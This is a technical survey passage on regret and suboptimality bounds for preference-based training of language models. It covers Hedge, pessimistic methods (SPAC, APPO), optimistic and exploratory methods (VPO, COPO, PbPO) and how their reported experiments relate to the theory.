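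The language-model experiment used survey answers from five countries, ranging from 309 examples for China to 712 for Japan. The ratio is 8.2, compared with 5 for equal groups, so the bound requires 64% more rounds for the same accuracy. About 247 of the Chinese examples were used for training. By Hoeffding's inequality, at 95% confidence, even a policy fixed in advance could have an accuracy on those examples that differs by up to 0.09 from its accuracy in the wider population, and extra rounds would not reduce this margin.

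The robust method had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than its ordinary counterpart on Gemma-2B, a small Google language model. However, the training run differed from the theorem in several ways. The algorithm returns the last policy instead of the average. The proof also relies on a result for players that move at the same time, but the algorithm updates the policy using the group weights it has just changed.

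The step sizes came from tuning. The step for the group weights was 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the researchers halved it whenever they cut the policy's learning rate. A step this small still has an effect because the experiment used a squared loss that starts at 2,500. Dividing by the smallest group's share of the data raises this to about 20,500, so the first update increases that group's weight by about 1%.

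### The cost at language-model scale

Jiang and Xie warn against reporting only how a bound depends on the error or on T and treating everything else as a constant. In one of their examples, the hidden factor grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task. For language models, even log n matters a great deal.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are n = 100,000^500 possible responses of 500 tokens, so log n is 500 × log(100,000), or about 5,756. Setting √(log n / (2T)) equal to 0.05 gives T ≈ 1.15 million rounds. At one minute per round, that would take more than two years.

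For payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous until T exceeds about 2,900. The online method of Asghari and colleagues matched offline training after at most about 310 rounds, so the worst-case bound cannot explain why it worked.

The count of possible responses is misleading because nearly all of them are gibberish, to which the reference policy gives almost no probability. Hedge can use this information by starting from π_ref instead of from equal weights. The upper bound on the growth of W stays the same. For the lower bound, any comparison policy π satisfies

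log E_π_ref[exp(ηG(y))] ≥ η E_π[G(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where G(y) is the total payoff of response y. The regret against π is then at most

KL(π ‖ π_ref)/η + ηT/8.

The divergence replaces log n. The two are equal if π_ref is uniform and π always gives the same response, so the earlier bound is a special case.

The reduction can be very large. A policy that draws 100 responses from π_ref and returns the best makes no response more than 100 times as likely as π_ref does, so its divergence is at most log 100, or about 4.6. Hedge needs about 920 rounds to come within 0.05 of this policy's average payoff. For rewards between 0 and 1, the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective has a divergence of at most 1/β, since a larger divergence would give it a lower objective value than π_ref. With β = 0.1, Hedge comes within 0.05 of that policy's average reward in at most 2,000 rounds.

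These guarantees are weaker in that they cover only policies reasonably close to the reference. If π_ref almost never produces the best responses, the divergence is large and so is the number of rounds. The calculation also assumes that Hedge can update every response's probability exactly, which a neural network can only approximate.

Treating each token as a separate decision also shrinks the logarithm. *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization* (Cassel and Rosenberg, 2024) analyses a policy that takes a mirror descent step after each episode. Part of its regret grows with the square root of log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions available at each step. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, log|A| is only 11.5, but the same term also contains H^(5/2), where H is the number of steps. Since the total loss in an episode is at most H, the excess factor is H^(3/2), or about 11,000 for 500 tokens.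 The algorithm also has to learn how its environment responds to actions, which is unnecessary for text, so the comparison overstates the extra regret for a language model.

### When another step size is better

The 1/√T step protects against arbitrary payoffs, but other step sizes can give lower regret when the losses have more structure. In the opening guessing game, regret grew only as log T because the squared loss curves upwards around its minimum. Guessing the running average moves the guess 1/t of the way towards the latest number. A KL penalty can supply similar curvature in preference optimisation.

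The step size can also be larger when each reward model closely resembles the last. The policy update can then use the latest scores to predict the next ones, and the step size need not shrink as T grows.

A policy that is re-solved exactly in every round does not need a small step size. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues analyse this case, as do Li and colleagues, so only the opposing player in their algorithms takes steps of order 1/√T. However, Li and colleagues note that their planning problem is NP-hard in general, and they assume access to a procedure that solves it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues allow an approximate solver with accuracy ε, which adds H²ε to the error of the averaged policy.

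## What can be guaranteed from a fixed set of preferences?

When no new comparisons arrive, further rounds only bring the policy and the reward model closer to the equilibrium of a game that the data have already fixed. The equilibrium policy's performance under the true reward depends on the data and on how the reward model scores responses that the data barely cover.

### Pessimistic fitting

Suppose one prompt has three responses, A, B and X, with true rewards 0, 1 and −2. The dataset holds 1,000 comparisons of B with A, of which B won 731, and one comparison of X with A, which X won by luck with a 12% chance. A's score is fixed at 0, and the other two scores can range from −3 to 3.

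Greedy fitting gives B a score of 1.00. It gives X the maximum score of 3, because a higher score always makes X's one win more likely. The policy then picks X and earns −2. A million more comparisons of B with A would not correct this mistake.

Pessimistic fitting also pushes down the policy's expected score. With a weight of λ = 0.1 on the negative log-likelihood, if the policy always picks X, the reward player cuts X's score from 3 to −3. This lowers the policy's value by 6 and raises the weighted negative log-likelihood by only 0.3. If the policy always picks B, the reward player cuts B's score only to 0.95, because with a thousand comparisons, further cuts would raise the weighted negative log-likelihood by more than they lowered the policy's value. At equilibrium the policy picks B 97% of the time and X 3% of the time, which gives a true reward of 0.92.

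### Self-Play with Adversarial Critic

Ji and colleagues built this idea into Self-Play with Adversarial Critic (SPAC), an alternating algorithm in which the reward player is the critic. Each round has three steps.

1. The current policy πₜ writes a response yⱼ to every prompt xⱼ in the dataset.
2. The critic chooses the reward model rₜ that minimises (1/N) Σⱼ [r(xⱼ, yⱼ) − r(xⱼ, yⱼ′)] + λ · L(r). Here yⱼ′ is a response from the reference policy to the same prompt, and L is the average negative log-likelihood over the N comparisons.
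3. The policy takes a mirror descent step, πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) · exp(η rₜ(x, y)). (The paper uses η for the inverse of this step size.)

After T rounds the algorithm returns the averaged policy.

A language model cannot carry out the third step exactly, and storing a separate reward model takes memory. The practical version removes both problems by using the substitution behind DPO. The mirror descent formula makes rₜ equal to log(πₜ₊₁/πₜ)/η plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels in the critic's loss. This leaves a single loss for the next policy. One term makes the policy's own latest responses less likely relative to those in the dataset, and the other is the DPO loss with πₜ as the reference policy. The method becomes ordinary DPO when run for a single round with a very large λ, and it becomes SPIN, an earlier self-play method that imitates the preferred responses,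 when λ = 0.

Earlier pessimistic methods optimised the policy against a lower bound on the reward of each response. This pointwise pessimism requires a confidence region, the set of all reward models that fit the data well enough, and it is unclear how to construct one for a neural network. SPAC needs pessimism only on average. The current policy's expected score, relative to the reference policy's, should not exceed its true value, but individual responses may still have inflated scores.

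In the three-response example, when the policy always picks B, lowering the score of X doesn't improve the critic's objective, so the score stays at 3. The policy then shifts towards X, and the critic lowers that score. SPAC therefore needs many rounds even though the data never change.

Average pessimism follows from the critic's minimisation. Since rₜ minimises the critic's loss, its loss is no higher than the true reward r⋆'s. Apart from sampling error, the estimated value of πₜ therefore exceeds its true value by at most λ · (L(r⋆) − L(rₜ)). Some reward models fit the data better than r⋆ does, but with F candidates this advantage in fit is at most log(F/δ)/N, with probability at least 1 − δ.

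### The guarantee and the coverage condition

The theorem assumes that the comparisons are independent, that both responses in each come from π_ref and that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The F candidate reward models must include the true reward, and all their scores must lie between −R and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the averaged policy then falls short of the best policy by at most, up to constants,

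Cκ √(log(F/δ)/N) + R √(log(F/δ)/N) + R √(KL(π⋆ ‖ π₁)/T).

This requires a step size η of order √(KL(π⋆ ‖ π₁)/T)/R and a λ that grows in proportion to C√N.

The factor κ is the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope over the possible reward differences. It is about 5 if differences never exceed 1, and about 150 if they can reach 5. It grows because when one response nearly always wins, it is hard to estimate from the comparisons how much better that response is.

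C is the coverage constant, which measures how well the data represent the best policy's responses. For a reward model r, let d(y, y′) be its error in the reward difference between two responses. Then

C² is the maximum over r of a ratio. The numerator is the average of d(y, y′)² with y drawn from π⋆ and y′ from π_ref, and the denominator is the same average with both drawn from π_ref.

If C is small, a reward model that is accurate on pairs like those in the dataset must also be accurate about the best policy's responses. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and the reference policy picks the better one with probability q. Then C = 1/√(2q), which is 1 when q is one half, about 7 when q is 1%, and infinite when q is zero.

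This condition concerns only the best policy, so the dataset may cover bad responses as thinly as it covers X. Greedy fitting, by contrast, needs good coverage of everything a policy might choose. Ji and colleagues cite classical results showing that, without such coverage, greedy methods can have a constant shortfall with constant probability. In the example, X has a 12% chance of winning its only comparison, however often annotators compare A and B.

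The proof bounds each part of the shortfall identity from the opening section. The policy learner's regret gives the term in T. Average pessimism limits the overrating of the current policy's responses to λ · (L(r⋆) − L(rₜ)). By the definition of C, the underrating of the best policy's responses is at most C times the typical error of rₜ on the dataset's pairs, and for any λ this is at most, again up to constants,

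C²κ²/λ + λ · (L(rₜ) − L(r⋆)) + λ · log(F/δ)/N.

Adding the limits on overrating and underrating cancels the two likelihood gaps and leaves C²κ²/λ + λ · log(F/δ)/N. A critic's distorted scores can underrate πₜ, but the likelihood penalty offsets the resulting error. Choosing λ in proportion to √N balances the two remaining parts and yields the first term of the theorem.

C² is never larger than the greatest ratio of π⋆ to π_ref over all responses, but this bound is weak for long texts because the ratio can grow exponentially with length, as Jiang and Xie warn. If the best policy makes every token of a 500-token response 1% more likely, the whole response is about 145 times as likely. At 10% per token, the factor is about 5 × 10²⁰. The coverage constant can be much smaller than the ratio suggests when the candidate reward models share a few features, because comparisons of some responses then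 also determine the scores of others.

### Why more rounds leave an error behind

Only the last term of the theorem shrinks as T grows. Suppose two responses differ in true reward by 0.1, so that the better one wins 52.5% of comparisons. In a dataset of 101 comparisons, the better response has a 31% chance of losing the majority. Any algorithm that follows the majority will then prefer the worse response, and further rounds can't correct this because they use the same 101 judgements.

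The same limit appears in settings that are not games. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) studied greedy fitting when the reward is a weighted sum of d features and the policy maximises the KL-regularised objective. The optimisation error falls exponentially with the number of steps, much faster than 1/√T, but a statistical error of order √(d/N) remains. If the true reward is not such a weighted sum, their RLHF bound also includes a constant that more steps or data cannot remove.

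### Adversarial policy optimisation

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimistic fitting to control problems, where annotators compare trajectories, each a sequence of H states and actions. Their algorithm, APPO, uses N labelled comparisons and U unlabelled pairs of trajectories from the reference policy. (The paper writes M and N for these counts.)

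APPO first fits a reward model r̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood and never refits it. Write Δ_r(π) for the expected total reward of π minus that of the reference policy, both under r. In each round the reward player looks for the r that minimises

Δ_r(πₜ) + λ · E|(r(τ) − r(τ′)) − (r̂(τ) − r̂(τ′))|,

averaging over the unlabelled pairs of trajectories τ and τ′. SPAC's critic pays for contradicting the judgements, whereas this player pays for departing from r̂. Unlabelled data are therefore enough to compute the penalty, and λ need only be slightly larger than the coverage constant, whatever the value of N.

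Trying out every intermediate policy on a robot is impractical, so the reward player in the full algorithm works with action values, the expected future reward after each action. Together with a model of the environment learned from the unlabelled data, these values imply a reward function rₜ. The policy takes a mirror descent step on the action values, with step size η = √(2 log|A| / (R²T)) for |A| possible actions. APPO returns the mixture of all T policies.

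The shortfall of πₜ under the true reward is exactly the sum of three parts:

- **Reward estimation:** Δ_r⋆(π⋆) − Δ_r̂(π⋆). This is the error of r̂ on the best policy's trajectories, which coverage and the number of comparisons control.
- **Optimisation:** Δ_r̂(π⋆) − Δ_rₜ(π⋆) + Δ_rₜ(πₜ) − Δ_r⋆(πₜ). Coverage limits the first difference to λ times the penalty's average gap for rₜ. Since rₜ nearly minimises the reward player's loss, the whole expression is at most λ times the same gap for the true reward, plus sampling error.
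- **Policy-update regret:** the reward of π⋆ minus that of πₜ, both under rₜ. Its average over the rounds is at most RH√(log|A|/(2T)).

The theorem assumes that the candidate models include the true reward, the true environment and the action values of every policy, and that a trajectory's total reward lies between 0 and R. It also needs a finite coverage constant C_TR, the largest ratio between the probabilities of a whole trajectory under the best policy and under the reference policy. Leaving out logarithms, the mixture's shortfall is then at most of order

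C_TR κ √(H/N) + RH √(HT/U) + RH/√T.

The middle term increases with T, so extra rounds can make the guarantee worse. Each policy depends on all the earlier action-value functions, so T rounds can produce exponentially many different policies from the same unlabelled data, and the sampling bound must hold for all of them. If U is 10,000 and every factor except T and U is set to one, the last two terms add up to 0.35 after 10 rounds, 0.20 after 100 and 0.35 again after 1,000. With the best choice of T, guaranteeing a shortfall of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ unlabelled pairs but only 1/ε² comparisons. An earlier method, FREEHAND, needs about 1/ε² of both, but it requires solving a nested optimisation problem that Kang and Oh describe as nearly intractable.

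This growth with T comes from the proof and may not occur in practice. It disappears in a simpler version of APPO that runs each new policy to collect fresh, unlabelled trajectories. A language model can always do this by sampling new responses. Ji and colleagues' bound has no such growth either, but their proof treats πₜ as if it were independent of the prompts that helped to produce it. Drawing fresh prompts in every round would justify this step without requiring new judgements.

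### Experiments with SPAC

Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. They trained it in three rounds, each on a different third of the data. SPIN also ran for three rounds, using the preferred responses as demonstrations, while DPO made two passes over the whole dataset. The table gives average scores over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

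| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAC | 63.05 | 64.35 | 64.47 |
| SPIN | 62.68 | 62.34 | 60.57 |

The starting model scored 60.10 and DPO 61.95. Zephyr, a public model trained with DPO from the same starting point, scored 62.29. About half of SPAC's total gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where its score rose from 43.0 to 55.8. On grade-school mathematics, DPO's score fell from 39.7 to 36.0, while SPAC finished at 40.9. All the runs used one random seed. The benchmarks do not measure GPT-4's preferences, so they provide little evidence about the quantity in the theorem.

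The algorithm that produced these scores also differs from the one in the proof. It ran for three rounds, far too few for a 1/√T guarantee, and the data changed between rounds. The theorem's λ grows like √N, which is about 245 for 60,000 comparisons. To avoid numerical instability, Ji and colleagues set λ to 1 and passed the critic's term through a log-sigmoid, which stops it from falling without limit.

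They also evaluated each round's policy separately. A mixture of the starting model and the three trained policies would score about 63.0, 1.5 points below the last policy but above DPO.

The model class may also be too large for the bound to be useful. A model with seven billion 16-bit parameters can encode so many reward functions that log F may be as large as 7.8 × 10¹⁰. With 60,000 comparisons, the statistical terms then exceed 1,000R, although no policy can fall short by more than 2R. A finer measure of the model's complexity could reduce these terms, but the theorem as stated does not explain the result.

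### Experiments with APPO

Kang and Oh used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with data from partly trained agents that succeeded about half the time. Each comparison was between two 25-step segments. The labels came from the simulator's true reward, and pairs with close rewards counted as ties. The strongest baseline, MR, applies implicit Q-learning, a standard offline reinforcement learning method, to the same fitted reward model that APPO uses. The last column gives implicit Q-learning with the true reward. All figures are percentage success rates with 500 comparisons, averaged over five seeds.

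| Task | MR | APPO | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 10.1 | 53.5 | 88.3 |
| Button press, with wall | 0.3 | 64.3 | 56.3 |
| Dial turn | 61.4 | 81.0 | 75.4 |
| Drawer open | 98.0 | 87.7 | 100.0 |
| Lever pull | 79.3 | 75.8 | 98.5 |
| Box close | 29.1 | 18.2 | 93.4 |
| Sweep | 87.0 | 26.8 | 98.3 |
| Sweep into | 28.4 | 24.1 | 78.8 |

APPO averages 53.9% and MR 49.2%, but APPO wins only three of the eight tasks. With 1,000 comparisons, APPO wins five and averages 56.1%, against 50.8% for MR. Over both settings, APPO has the best average rank, 2.1, followed by MR at 2.3. Three other baselines, one of which learns without a reward model, have average ranks between 3.1 and 4.4. Results vary widely between seeds, and APPO's standard deviations reach 21 points.

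The tested version replaces each exact minimisation with small gradient steps on batches of data, taking 250,000 steps in total. It has no model of the environment, so it uses the next state recorded in the data. It also adds an entropy bonus and several standard techniques for stabilising value estimates. The reported figures are averages over the last five checkpoints, not results for the mixture of all policies. Kang and Oh found that APPO learns with a wide range of values for λ, though tuning λ improves performance and stability.

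### Does pessimism tie the policy to mediocre data?

A cautious reward player lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses, so a policy trained against it may stay close to the responses in the dataset. If those responses are mediocre, the policy's responses could be too.

The bounds support a narrower version of this objection. SPAC's proof never uses the fact that π⋆ is optimal, so it also holds for any other policy π, with coverage constant C(π). At a fixed λ, it limits how far the same averaged policy can fall short of each such π, and this limit grows with C(π)². The constant is 1 for the reference policy, so with enough data and rounds the averaged policy cannot be much worse than the reference. It can be far better if the dataset contains good responses, even rare ones.

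In the earlier example, the reference policy picks the better of two responses with probability q. If the rewards are 1 and 0, it earns only 0.01 on average at q = 1%. The coverage term then requires 50 times as many comparisons as at q = 50%, which is a lot but still possible. At q = one in a million, it requires 500,000 times as many. The frequency of good responses therefore matters more than the average quality of the data, and the objection is correct when good responses are rare enough.

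A KL penalty causes a similar loss that more data need not reduce. Nika and colleagues' bounds include a term equal to β times the divergence between the best policy and the reference, and this term persists as N grows unless β shrinks. The loss from pessimism shrinks as 1/√N, mainly where comparisons exist. In the three-response example, B lost only 0.05 of its score.

The robot tasks also provide some evidence. On many offline benchmarks, a cautious algorithm can succeed even with meaningless rewards by staying close to good data. Kang and Oh avoided this by choosing datasets on which random or constant rewards fail. On five of the eight tasks, APPO exceeded the roughly 50% success rate of the agents that supplied the data, so pessimism did not limit it to their level. On the sweep task, however, MR reached 87% with the same data and the same fitted reward model, so APPO's 27% must be due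 to its training method, possibly to too much caution.

Some of the lost reward is unavoidable. Suppose X had a true reward of 2 instead of −2 and deserved to win its single comparison. The dataset would be identical, so the pessimistic policy would still pick X only 3% of the time and earn 1.03 instead of 2. Greedy fitting would earn 2 in this case and −2 in the other. Distinguishing the two cases requires more comparisons that include X, whatever the fitting method.

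## How much regret is incurred when every round collects new preferences?

If annotators are still available, the policy can produce response X again and let them judge whether it deserved its only win. Some of the responses it tries this way will be poor, and cumulative suboptimality adds up their cost under the true reward. The standard guarantee is that this sum grows no faster than √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as 1/√T. (A KL penalty can slow the growth further.)

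Collecting new comparisons does not achieve this by itself. In the opening section's example, the policy always chose the same response, so annotators never saw the better one. A real language model varies its responses, but if the chance of producing a better one is only one in a million, finding it by ordinary sampling will take about a million attempts.

### Optimistic fitting

Suppose response A is familiar and response B is new. B's true reward is higher by 1, so B wins 73% of their comparisons. While the reward model ranks B higher, the policy produces B and annotators compare it with A. Once the reward model ranks A higher, the policy produces only A, so annotators never see B again.

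Greedy fitting abandons B as soon as B has lost more comparisons than it has won, and the policy then stays with A permanently. The chance that this ever happens is 1/e, or about 37%, mostly because B may lose its first comparison.

Optimistic fitting subtracts α times the value of the best policy from the negative log-likelihood. With A's score fixed at 0 and no KL penalty, this value is the larger of B's score and 0. The reward model then scores B above A until B's losses outnumber its wins by more than α. With α = 3.5, that takes a deficit of four, which B has a 1.8% chance of ever reaching. If B were worse than A by 1, the policy would incur regret for about nine comparisons on average before dropping it.

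In the shortfall identity from the opening section, optimism limits how far the reward model can underrate the best policy's responses. The model may instead overrate the current policy's responses, but annotators judge those next, and their preferences tend to correct the error.

### Value-incentivised preference optimisation

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* turned this idea into an algorithm, VPO, in 2024. The 2026 monograph by Chen and colleagues uses it as the main example of online RLHF. In each round, annotators compare two responses from the current policy, and two updates follow:

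rₜ₊₁ = argmin_r { ℓ(r, Dₜ) − α · J*(r) }, where J*(r) = max_π J(r, π),

πₜ₊₁ = argmax_π J(rₜ₊₁, π).

Here ℓ is the total negative log-likelihood of Dₜ, the comparisons collected so far. The reward update is optimistic, while the policy update is the usual one.

As written, the reward update has no solution, because adding an ever larger constant to all rewards raises J* without limit and leaves ℓ unchanged. The 2024 paper therefore allows only reward models whose average score is zero on the responses of a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. The monograph subtracts that average from J*, which has the same effect.

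Neither update needs a separate reward model, because the substitution behind DPO also works for J*. With the average reward under π_cal subtracted, J*(r) equals

−β · E_π_cal[log π_r(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)].

The two updates then merge into a single loss for the policy, which is the DPO loss plus αβ times the average log-probability that the policy gives to the calibration policy's responses. This optimistic term makes those responses less likely. Reversing its sign makes them more likely and gives a pessimistic method for fixed data.

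In a simulation with ten possible responses, averaged over 50 runs, VPO had slightly higher cumulative suboptimality than greedy fitting over the first 100 rounds and lower cumulative suboptimality later. The benefit was less clear with a 7-billion-parameter language model, trained for three rounds with a small ranking model choosing between responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, VPO's length-adjusted win rates after each round were 22.5%, 21.8% and 22.2%. Those for iterative DPO, taken from an earlier paper, were 20.5%, 22.1% and 22.2%.

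### Why the regret grows as √T

VPO's theorem assumes linear rewards: r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), with d fixed features φ and d learned weights θ. Suppose that all scores lie between −R and R. The proof splits each round's shortfall exactly into two parts:

J(r⋆, π⋆) − J(r⋆, πₜ) = [J*(r⋆) − J*(rₜ)] + [J(rₜ, πₜ) − J(r⋆, πₜ)].

The first bracket is positive only if rₜ was not optimistic enough. The second measures how much rₜ overrates the current policy.

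1. **Confidence set.** Since rₜ minimises the reward update's objective, the first bracket is at most (ℓ(r⋆) − ℓ(rₜ))/α. With F candidate reward models and probability at least 1 − δ, this difference in fit is at most 2 log(F/δ) minus twice the disagreement between rₜ and r⋆. The disagreement is a squared distance between the choice probabilities that they predict, summed over pairs from all the earlier policies. A reward model can therefore fit the data slightly better than the truth, but only if it mostly agrees with the truth on past pairs. The models that pass this test form a confidence set, although VPO never has to construct it.

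2. **Per-round error.** The KL terms in the second bracket cancel, leaving (θₜ − θ⋆) · xₜ, where xₜ is the average feature vector of πₜ's responses. Let Σₜ be the identity matrix plus the sum of xₛxₛᵀ over earlier rounds s. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error is at most the product of two factors. One is the size of θₜ − θ⋆ as measured by Σₜ, which is small if rₜ was accurate for earlier policies. The other is wₜ = √(xₜᵀ Σₜ⁻¹ xₜ), the novelty of the current policy's responses.

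3. **Elliptical potential.** A policy cannot keep finding novel directions in a space with only d dimensions. Each round multiplies the determinant of Σₜ by 1 + wₜ², and for feature vectors of length at most 1 the determinant cannot exceed (1 + T/d)^d. It follows that Σₜ min(wₜ², 1) ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d). The sum of the novelties themselves, each capped at 1, is then at most √(2dT log(1 + T/d)). With d = 100 and a million rounds, the average novelty is at most 0.043.

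The disagreement enters the first step with a minus sign and the second with a plus sign, so a suitable α makes the two cancel. Apart from smaller terms and constants, the remaining bound is

T log(F/δ)/α + α E² d, with E = exp(2R + R/β).

Choosing α in proportion to √T balances these terms and gives a total of order E√(dT log(F/δ)).

Both the 2024 paper and the monograph state the result as E√(dT), times another factor if π_cal differs from π_ref. But the proof assumes that F is finite, and d continuous weights allow infinitely many reward models. Approximating them with a finite grid makes log |F| roughly proportional to d, so the bound for linear rewards is closer to Ed√T.

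*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* uses the confidence set more directly. Its method, COPO, adds a bonus to the policy's estimated value. The bonus is the radius of the set times the novelty of the policy's responses. The shortfall in each round is then at most twice the bonus, and summing over rounds gives a regret bound of κd√T, where κ is the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope. If every response has its own feature, a response that has appeared n times has novelty of about 1/√n. The practical version therefore trains a small network to estimate n for each prompt and response.

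### Comparing the right pairs

VPO's constant E includes exp(R/β) because the proof and the annotators compare different kinds of response pairs, not because of the sigmoid. The proof requires rₜ to be accurate about the difference in reward between an earlier policy's responses and the calibration policy's, but annotators compared two responses both from the earlier policy. Only the KL penalty connects these two kinds of pair, by ensuring that every policy gives each response at least exp(−2R/β) times its reference probability.

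This can cause a failure. Let the true reward be 0 for A and 1 for B, and let the reference and calibration policies both choose A 40% of the time and B 60%. Set β = 0.1 and let the fitted reward gap range from −1 to 1. Suppose the first pair drawn from the reference policy contains two identical responses, so it gives no information. The bonus alone then determines the reward model. The bonus measures how far the best policy could outperform the calibration policy, and because the calibration policy picks B more often, there is more to gain if A is better. The bonus is 0.51 for the reward model that favours A and 0.35 for the one that favours B.

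VPO therefore selects B only about once in 14,700 responses, so the first comparison between A and B takes about 7,300 rounds on average. At β = 0.05, it takes about 160 million rounds.

In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan argue that optimistic methods may collect comparisons that don't reduce the uncertainty that matters for improving the policy. They prove that these methods' regret can grow linearly for an exponentially long time. The monograph by Chen and colleagues explains that Li and Yan change VPO in two ways. They use the current policy as the calibration policy, and they have annotators compare a response from the previous policy with one from the current policy.

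In the example, the bonus now measures the possible improvement over a policy that almost always picks A. The bonus favours the reward model in which B is better, so the next policy picks B and annotators almost certainly compare B with A.

For a finite list of responses, Li and Yan prove a regret bound of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), with only polynomial dependence on the other quantities. The exponent is 0.52 for β = 0.1 and 0.67 for β = 1, so the bound grows faster than √T, but it avoids the exponential constant.

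### Preference-based policy optimisation

Another solution is to use a separate policy for exploration. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) does this with an algorithm called PbPO. Each of its K episodes collects one comparison and has two steps.

1. An "enhancer" policy looks for the responses whose features differ from the previous policy's in the most novel way, using the same measure of novelty as above. Annotators compare one response from the enhancer with one from the previous policy.
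2. The main policy solves a min-max problem over a confidence set. The set contains every reward model whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζₖ of the best, where ζₖ is of order d log k:

πₖ = argmax_π min_r { E_π[r] − E_πₖ₋₁[r] }, with r in the confidence set.

The second step is pessimistic because it maximises the improvement over the previous policy that holds for every plausible reward model. All the deliberate exploration comes from the enhancer.

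If the confidence set includes the true reward, the shortfall of πₖ is at most the error of some reward model in the set on the difference between π⋆ and πₖ₋₁. This error is at most the radius of the set times the novelty of that difference. The enhancer already provides a difference at least as novel, and annotators have just compared a pair that tests it. The elliptical potential therefore bounds the sum over rounds, with no factor of exp(R/β).

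Jia proves an upper bound of order κd√K on cumulative suboptimality, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a lower bound of order d√K for any algorithm. The factor of d is therefore unavoidable for linear rewards, at least without a KL penalty. If the reward is a sum over H tokens, with separate weights for each position, the upper bound becomes κdH^(3/2)√K and the lower bound dH√K. Jia calls these bounds nearly optimal, but the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that includes κ, which can be very large.

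In PbPO and the method of Xiong and colleagues, the regret covers only the main policy, so the exploring policy may produce terrible responses without increasing it. This makes sense if only paid annotators see those responses, but less so if the comparisons come from ordinary users. VPO's regret does cover the policy that generates the comparisons.

The table compares the main methods by the average gap from the best policy after N comparisons. It omits logarithms in N and factors that depend on the reward range, which grow exponentially with that range for every method. Exploratory preference optimisation (Xie et al., 2024) adds a bonus to the DPO loss much as VPO does, but its analysis treats each token as a decision and does not assume linear rewards.

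| Method | Main assumptions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative preference learning (Xiong and colleagues, 2023) | Linear rewards, KL penalty, large batches, separate exploring policy | d/√N, for the best round |
| VPO (2024) | Linear rewards, KL penalty, fixed calibration policy | √(d/N) as stated, about d/√N for continuous weights |
| Exploratory preference optimisation (Xie and colleagues, 2024) | P candidate policies that include the optimal one, KL penalty | √(c log P / N), where c measures how hard the problem is to explore |
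| Count-based exploration (2025) | Linear rewards, KL penalty, explicit confidence set | d/√N |
| PbPO (Jia) | Linear rewards, no KL penalty, separate exploring policy | d/√N |

### PbPO on five benchmarks

Jia tested PbPO on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA2 and Qwen2, over 300 episodes of 32 comparisons each, and GPT-4 chose the preferred responses. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds. "Start" is the model before preference training. "Best rival" is the highest score among offline and online DPO, offline and online PPO (a standard reinforcement learning method), and a method that imitates the best of ten sampled responses. The PbPO figures are for the version with token-level rewards.

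| Benchmark | LLaMA2: start | Best rival | PbPO | Qwen2: start | Best rival | PbPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.6 | 46.8 | 54.3 | 61.4 | 68.2 | 68.0 |
| AGIEval (exams) | 34.3 | 35.6 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| ARC-C (science) | 66.7 | 68.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 48.3 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 49.3 | 51.7 | 60.2 | 75.5 | 79.2 | 87.2 |

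PbPO wins nine of the ten comparisons, often by a wide margin. On LLaMA2 it raises the starting model's average by 9.2 points, while no rival raises it by more than 2.4. The sequence-level version does almost as well, averaging 57.1 against 57.6 on LLaMA2 and 71.8 against 72.4 on Qwen2.

Tests on LLaMA2 indicate that the min-max step contributed more to the gains than exploration did. Replacing the enhancer with a second sample from the previous policy lowered the final scores, but replacing the min-max step with ordinary reward fitting and policy optimisation lowered them much more. The practical algorithm drops the strict confidence set for the reward model. Instead, it updates the reward model with gradient steps that lower the policy's advantage over the previous policy, with a penalty for fitting the comparisons badly.

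The reward model was a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so the theorem's assumption of fixed features holds unusually well. But LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 such features and the experiment used 9,600 comparisons, so d/√N is about 42. The bound is this number times κ and the maximum size of a reward, but no policy can fall short by more than twice that maximum, so the theorem does not explain the results.

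### The cost of a wide reward range

If regret is d√T, the average gap is d/√T. With d = 100 features, an average gap of 0.1 requires (100/0.1)², or a million, comparisons. Grouping comparisons into batches need not raise this number. For both VPO and the count-based method, collecting m comparisons per round divides the regret by √m, so the average gap still depends on the total number of comparisons. However, there must be enough rounds, because each one explores only a few of the d directions.

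The calculation leaves out κ, the reciprocal of the sigmoid's smallest slope. The slope at a reward difference z is 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)), so κ is about 22,000 if differences can reach 10. A bound of κd√T then multiplies the number of comparisons required by 22,000², bringing the total to about 5 × 10¹⁴.

A reward difference of 10 means the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. This is plausible for a question with one correct answer, where annotators should almost never prefer a wrong one. Suppose response A has reward 0 and two good responses have rewards 10 and 11. The good responses lose to A in 0.0045% and 0.0017% of comparisons, respectively. Identifying the better one with 95% confidence from these results takes about 200,000 comparisons with A for each. If annotators compare the two good responses directly, 11 comparisons are enough.

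The number of comparisons needed therefore does grow exponentially when the opponent is weak, although the κ² in the bound overstates the growth. In this example, the number grows in proportion to κ, because nearly certain outcomes also have little random variation.

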